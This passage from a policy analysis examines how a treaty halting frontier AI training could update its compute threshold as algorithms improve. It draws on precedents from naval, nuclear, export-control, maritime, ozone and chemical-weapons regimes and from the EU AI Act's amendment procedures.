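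The plan leaves the adjustment to the government, but negotiators could make it automatic. For example, the compute limit could fall tenfold whenever a model trained within it scored above 130 on the Epoch index, the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspectors would discover such a model only after it had been trained, so the trigger has to be well below any dangerous level. A score of 130 is 44 points below the November 2026 record, which seems a reasonable margin unless a new method could raise scores that much in a single training run.

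*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI company Cohere, recommends focusing on models that score in the upper percentiles of regularly updated benchmarks. Regulators would then rarely need to revise the threshold. This could work for deciding which models to examine, but not for a halt. Some models would always be in the top 5%, even if they were all harmless, and the other 95% could keep becoming more capable as long as the top models improved too.

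Cohere also warns that compute thresholds encourage developers to hold down their compute and improve models in other ways. A limit that fell every year would strengthen this incentive. Developers would put more effort into efficiency, and the resulting gains would lower an indexed limit further.

### A sudden jump

Suppose efficiency triples each year for three years, exactly as the negotiators assumed, so the limit has fallen from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22. Someone then invents a method that needs 20 times less compute. A run at the limit can now do the work of 2 × 10^25 drafting-date operations. The five rules would react differently:

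- **Fixed schedule:** The limit keeps falling threefold a year, but it stays 20 times too high.
- **Efficiency index:** The limit falls to 1.9 × 10^21 once officials learn of the method and measure it.
- **Relative limit:** Nothing changes, because the largest run is no larger than before.
- **Freeze at activation:** The halt covers the new training only if inspectors realise that it would produce a better model than any on the list.
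- **Expiry:** The parties can respond at the next renewal.

The index works best, but it could still respond too slowly. A thousand H100s at half their rated speed can perform 3.7 × 10^22 operations in 21 hours, so a six-month delay would give a developer time for about 200 runs of that size. If a single run could be catastrophic, any rule that changes the threshold only after a measurement is inadequate.

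The whitelist in the MIRI draft would work sooner, because it prohibits unapproved methods in any run above 10^22 operations, regardless of the current limit. Below that size, a developer could use the new method freely, and a run just under 10^22 operations would achieve as much as 5.4 × 10^24 operations did at the drafting date, more than five times the original ban threshold. Negotiators who expect sudden jumps would therefore need a lower monitoring threshold as well as a whitelist.

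They could also use whichever limit is lower, the schedule's or the index's. In the five-year example, an index with a six-month delay would give a limit of 3.1 × 10^20, which is 2.4 times too high, while the schedule's limit is 32 times too high. If companies hid all their progress, the schedule would still lower the limit to 4.1 × 10^21. The combination would not help if the negotiators had guessed too high a rate, because the schedule would then always give the lower limit, and the parties would have to agree to raise it.

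## Procedures for changing a technical definition in law and treaties

A treaty also needs rules for correcting a formula that goes wrong, including who decides, how they vote and when the new number takes effect. Governments have about a century of experience with such rules, mostly in fields that changed more slowly than AI.

### Tons and kilotons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy by weight. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and battleships and battlecruisers together could not exceed 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have, because its parties had to scrap dozens of large warships.

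Weight is an input to fighting power, and naval architects learned to get more from each ton. They welded hulls instead of riveting them, chose lighter alloys and installed boilers that gave more power per ton, which left more of the allowance for guns and armour. They also designed ships to fall outside the treaty's definitions. The treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it weighed more than 10,000 tons, so Japan planned the *Ryujo* at about 8,000 tons to keep it from counting toward its quota. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this gap by defining carriers regardless of weight, but that took a new conference and another round of ratifications.

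The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required the United States to arrange a conference, once the treaty had been in force for eight years, to consider whether technical developments called for amendments. That interval was reasonable for battleships, which took several years to build. But if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, after eight years developers could do as much within a fixed compute limit as they could have done with 6,561 times that compute at the start.

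The 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty applies to the size of the explosion rather than the design of the weapon, and it did not become outdated during a long delay. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in July 1974, but it did not enter into force until December 1990. Both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime. Weapons laboratories could make a 150-kiloton warhead lighter or cheaper during those 16 years, but no design improvement could bring a larger explosion within the limit.

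The parties argued about measurement instead. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic recordings. They disagreed for years about the conversion because the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries shock waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada. A 1990 protocol provided for measurements at the test site.

Even a cap on an effect can fail to cover some of the danger. A warhead's ability to destroy a missile silo depends on how close it lands as well as its yield. By the usual approximation, halving its miss distance helps as much as increasing its yield eightfold. Missiles became far more accurate after 1974, so a 150-kiloton warhead became more dangerous to a silo without breaking any limit.

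A compute threshold resembles the tonnage limit, while a capability threshold is closer to the limit on yield. But inspectors have no instrument that measures capability as well as a seismometer measures yield.

### American limits on computer exports

The United States has tried to keep a limit on computing up to date. From the early 1990s, it controlled exports of powerful computers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The general control level rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

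According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), the US government sorted countries into four tiers in January 1996, from close allies to states it accused of supporting terrorism. The third tier, for countries that raised proliferation or security concerns, included China and Russia. Civilian buyers in this tier could receive computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence, and military buyers up to 2,000.

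Congress tightened these rules in November 1997, after Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Exporters had to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Under the provision reproduced in *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, they needed a licence if any of five senior officials objected in writing. The President could change this threshold, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days.

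| Notification level | Report to Congress | Took effect | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 MTOPS | None (Congress set it) | November 1997 | None |
| 6,500 MTOPS | 26 July 1999 | 23 January 2000 | 181 days |
| 12,500 MTOPS | Early 2000 | August 2000 | About 180 days |
| 28,000 MTOPS | 30 August 2000 | 26 February 2001 | 180 days |
| 85,000 MTOPS | 19 January 2001 | 20 March 2001 | 60 days |
| 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | 3 February 2006 | 24 April 2006 | 80 days |

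The Bureau of Export Administration justified the first increase by saying that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely available to control. The old level still applied for another six months, during which Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and ran advertisements boasting that the government classed it as a weapon.

By early 2001 the procedure could not keep up with the administration's decisions. The administration considered 28,000 MTOPS a "realistic and enforceable control level" (Federal Register, 2000), but that level could not take effect until 26 February. On 19 January, his last full day in office, President Clinton had already sent Congress a report raising it to 85,000. Congress had by then shortened the waiting period to 60 days, and the higher level took effect on 20 March (White House, 2006), 22 days after the 28,000 level.

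From November 1997 to March 2001 the notification level rose more than 42-fold, or about threefold a year. This matches the lower estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, so the episode is a fair test of whether officials can keep up with such a pace. They roughly kept up over the whole period, but the level stayed the same for more than two years and then changed four times in 14 months.

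Agreement with other countries added more delay. The United States coordinates its export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 40 member states in 2006 and decides by consensus. In December 2002 the group raised the general control level on its list to 190,000 MTOPS. A year later, the United States published the rule that raised its own level from 28,000 to match.

#### Replacing the unit

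Eventually the unit itself, MTOPS, became a poor measure of computing power. It counted short, low-precision operations, which cheap chips could by then do very quickly for video and sound. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that counting these operations overstated the scientific computing power of ordinary machines by up to a factor of two. MTOPS also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from specialised "vector" supercomputers, although the vector machines mattered more for national security.

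The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only 64-bit floating-point operations. It multiplies the speed of vector processors by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3. A vector machine therefore reached the new limit of 0.75 at 0.83 trillion operations a second, while an ordinary cluster reached it at 2.5 trillion. The bureau itself described the weight of 0.3 as a rough approximation.

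People had suggested alternatives since 1999, including counting processors, but all of them raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The US government reviewed the matter in 2004, made its proposal to the Wassenaar states in April 2005 and got their agreement in December. The American rule took effect in April 2006. It had taken about five years to reach a proposal, and the change took another year after that.

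Officials converted some of the older limits by finding a chip whose speed matched the old number, calculating its speed with the new formula and rounding up. They could do the same with a preserved model if a halt treaty had to change from one capability index to another. Negotiators based one of the new Wassenaar levels on manufacturers' projections of the chips that would be in production at the end of 2007, such as an Itanium processor running at 4 GHz. The projections looked only two years ahead, but Intel never sold an Itanium that fast.

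Officials also forgot to update some of the numbers. A rule about processing licence applications still used a cut-off of 500 MTOPS in 2006, eight years after the main control level had risen above it. The MIRI draft uses different thresholds for the ban, post-training and monitoring, and a separate limit for clusters. Its parties would do better to set one number and define the others as fractions of it than to rely on someone remembering to change them all.

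Every revision in the table up to 2001 loosened the controls, because faster computers kept becoming ordinary products. The 180-day waiting period gave Congress time to object. Negotiators of a halt would mostly need to lower their limit, and a waiting period would then let developers keep training under the old limit after their methods had made it too high. The treaty could let reductions take effect at once and keep the waiting period for increases.

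### Changing a list without ratifying a treaty

An ordinary treaty amendment binds only the states that ratify it. This used to block changes to the rules for ships. Governments adopted several sets of amendments to their 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but none entered into force because too few governments accepted them.

Shipping conventions since the 1970s have therefore used **tacit acceptance**, under which silence counts as consent. For the annexes to MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, the procedure works like this:

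1. A committee of the International Maritime Organization adopts the change by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting.
2. The parties then have at least ten months to object.
3. The change fails if a third of the parties object, or if parties with half the world's merchant tonnage do.
4. Otherwise it enters into force six months later. A government that objected can stay outside it.

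The committee approved stricter limits on sulphur in marine fuel in April 2008 and adopted them that October. They entered into force in July 2010, 27 months after the approval. That would be much too slow for a single new compute limit, but the committee adopted a schedule of limits. The main limit fell from 4.5% sulphur to 3.5% in 2012 and 0.5% in 2020, so one slow decision covered more than a decade.

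The individual opt-out makes sense for shipping, since a ship that burns dirty fuel does limited harm to everyone else. The same opt-out would not work in a halt, because if China could exempt its laboratories from a lower compute limit, the United States would have no reason to accept that limit.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, can change how much of a listed substance each country may produce or consume. These changes are called **adjustments**. A government must circulate its proposal six months before the annual meeting. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the proposal, if they include a majority of the developing countries present and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party six months after the formal notice goes out, and no party can opt out.

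In March 2007 several governments proposed phasing out HCFCs, a group of refrigerant chemicals, about a decade earlier than planned. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in September, and the adjustment took effect on 14 May 2008, about 14 months after the proposals. Adding a new substance, however, requires an amendment that countries must ratify. The parties decided in October 2016 to control HFCs, a different group of refrigerants, but the amendment did not enter into force until January 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022. A halt treaty could similarly let the technical body adjust the number of operations, while governments would decide whether to replace compute with another measure.

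The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, including the schedules of chemicals:

1. A member sends its proposal to the director-general, who evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The executive council makes a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal.
3. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved.
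4. If anyone objects, the full conference of members decides.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the members receive notice of it.

A change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals takes about a year if no country objects, but an objection can make it take longer. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok nerve agents in October 2018, seven months after the Salisbury attack. The convention's executive council recommended the change in January 2019, but an objection sent the matter to the conference of member states, which approved it in November. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the proposal. The delay did limited harm because the convention's purpose-based ban already covered these agents.

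A change that binds a government internationally may not change its domestic law. In 2006 an American appeals court refused to enforce a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties as federal law, partly because it doubted that an international body could make such law without Congress. The case concerned exemptions for a pesticide, not an adjustment to the protocol's schedule. Congress had already told the Environmental Protection Agency to tighten its rules if that schedule became stricter. An American law implementing a halt would need a similar instruction, or each new compute limit might require a vote in Congress.

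### Powers to change AI thresholds

The EU has the most developed procedure for AI. Under the European Commission's text of Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission issues under powers in an existing law. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states, and the act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. Either can extend this period to six months.

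The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to change the number. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the European Commission would brief governments that September on its plans for the threshold, and that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a threshold review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But the criteria for designating models individually, the other way to keep the category current, had become a lower priority, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026).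 By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although tens of models were about to pass the existing one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

The threshold was still 10^25 in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and the Commission appears not to have changed it since. Meanwhile, the EU amended the Act itself. The Commission published its draft amendments on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), and the Parliament and the member governments adopted the resulting law on 29 May 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). This full legislative process took just over six months, while the supposedly quick procedure for changing the threshold went unused. The obstacle was probably a lack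 of agreement on whether to raise or lower the threshold, which a faster procedure would not resolve.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them, by passing a bill. An ordinary Californian law takes effect on the first of January after it passes, so a recommendation would usually take at least a year to change anything.

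The MIRI draft has the fastest procedure. The director-general of its technical body may change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and the United States and China, the council's first members, can each veto it. The same rule applies to changes in the size of monitored clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research.

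Suppose the director-general lowers the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 operations because a laboratory has found a much more efficient method. If the United States approves and China does not, the threshold goes back to 10^24 a month later, although the method still exists. A developer with a planned run could wait until then. A short clause could settle two questions the draft leaves open: whether the director-general may issue the same change again on the thirty-first day, and whether a run that began lawfully under the old threshold has to stop.

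Voting rules matter less than they seem to while the council has only two members. In another version of the text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, exemptions from the ban need a two-thirds majority of the council, which means both members must agree.

### Delay and drift

If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a fixed compute limit loosens by a factor of g^(m/12) during the m months it takes to amend it.

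| Procedure | Time to take effect | Loosening if g = 3 | Loosening if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI emergency change | Immediate | None | None |
| US computer exports from 2001 | 60 days | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| EU delegated act | At least 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| US computer exports before 2001 | 180 days | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| California's yearly review | About a year | 3-fold | 6-fold |
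| Montreal adjustment on HCFCs | 14 months | 3.6-fold | 8.1-fold |
| Chemical schedules, Novichok agents | 20 months | 6.2-fold | 20-fold |
| MARPOL sulphur limits | 27 months | 12-fold | 56-fold |

These times exclude the months or years officials take to notice the problem and draft a proposal, so every procedure is slower than it appears here. They are also calculated as if each decision set the number that was right on the day of the proposal. Decision-makers can instead set a number meant for a later date, as the shipping committee did with sulphur.

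Suppose the parties revise the limit every year by a procedure that takes 14 months. The limit in force is then based on information between 14 and 26 months old. With sixfold gains each year, a limit set without allowing for this lag would be up to 49 times too high. If each decision instead set a limit that fell threefold a year from the day of the proposal, the limit would be at most 4.5 times too high (2^(26/12)), even though the assumed rate was only half the true one. A Montreal-style procedure could therefore keep pace with steady progress if the parties used it every year. It would be too slow for a sudden twentyfold jump, which only something like the emergency power in the MIRI draft could address in time.

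While a treaty is dormant, a slow procedure does no immediate damage, because the limit is not yet stopping anything. The number's age matters on the activation date. The greater risk in the dormant years is that nobody revises the number at all. The EU left its threshold unchanged even though it had a permanent staff, enforcement was about to begin and governments were asking for a change. A dormant treaty would have fewer staff, less imminent enforcement and less pressure from governments.

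There may be no one with the authority to change the definition before the halt begins. The MIRI draft creates its director-general and council when the agreement enters into force, which is also when its halt begins, so the emergency power would not exist during a wait. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, open for signature since 1996 and still not in force, has the same defect. Its preparatory commission runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, but the parties can propose amendments only after entry into force, and one of the treaty's annexes still lists Zaire, which changed its name in 1997.

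Negotiators could avoid this by bringing the treaty into force early and suspending only the halt. The technical body would then exist throughout the wait, and the treaty could require it to publish a new compute limit every year. Tacit acceptance would suit these updates because a government that had stopped paying attention would consent by default.

To prevent a single government from blocking a new compute limit, the treaty could borrow a rule from the World Trade Organization, whose members adopt a ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. A new limit would likewise stand unless the United States and China both rejected it. Neither is likely to give a technical body unlimited power to set the limit this way, but they might accept the rule within bounds, for example if the body could lower the limit by at most a factor of ten each year and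 could never raise it without their consent. The same rule could apply to emergency changes once the halt began. An emergency reduction would then last beyond 30 days unless both governments voted to undo it, so one government's veto could no longer restore a limit that inspectors knew was too high.
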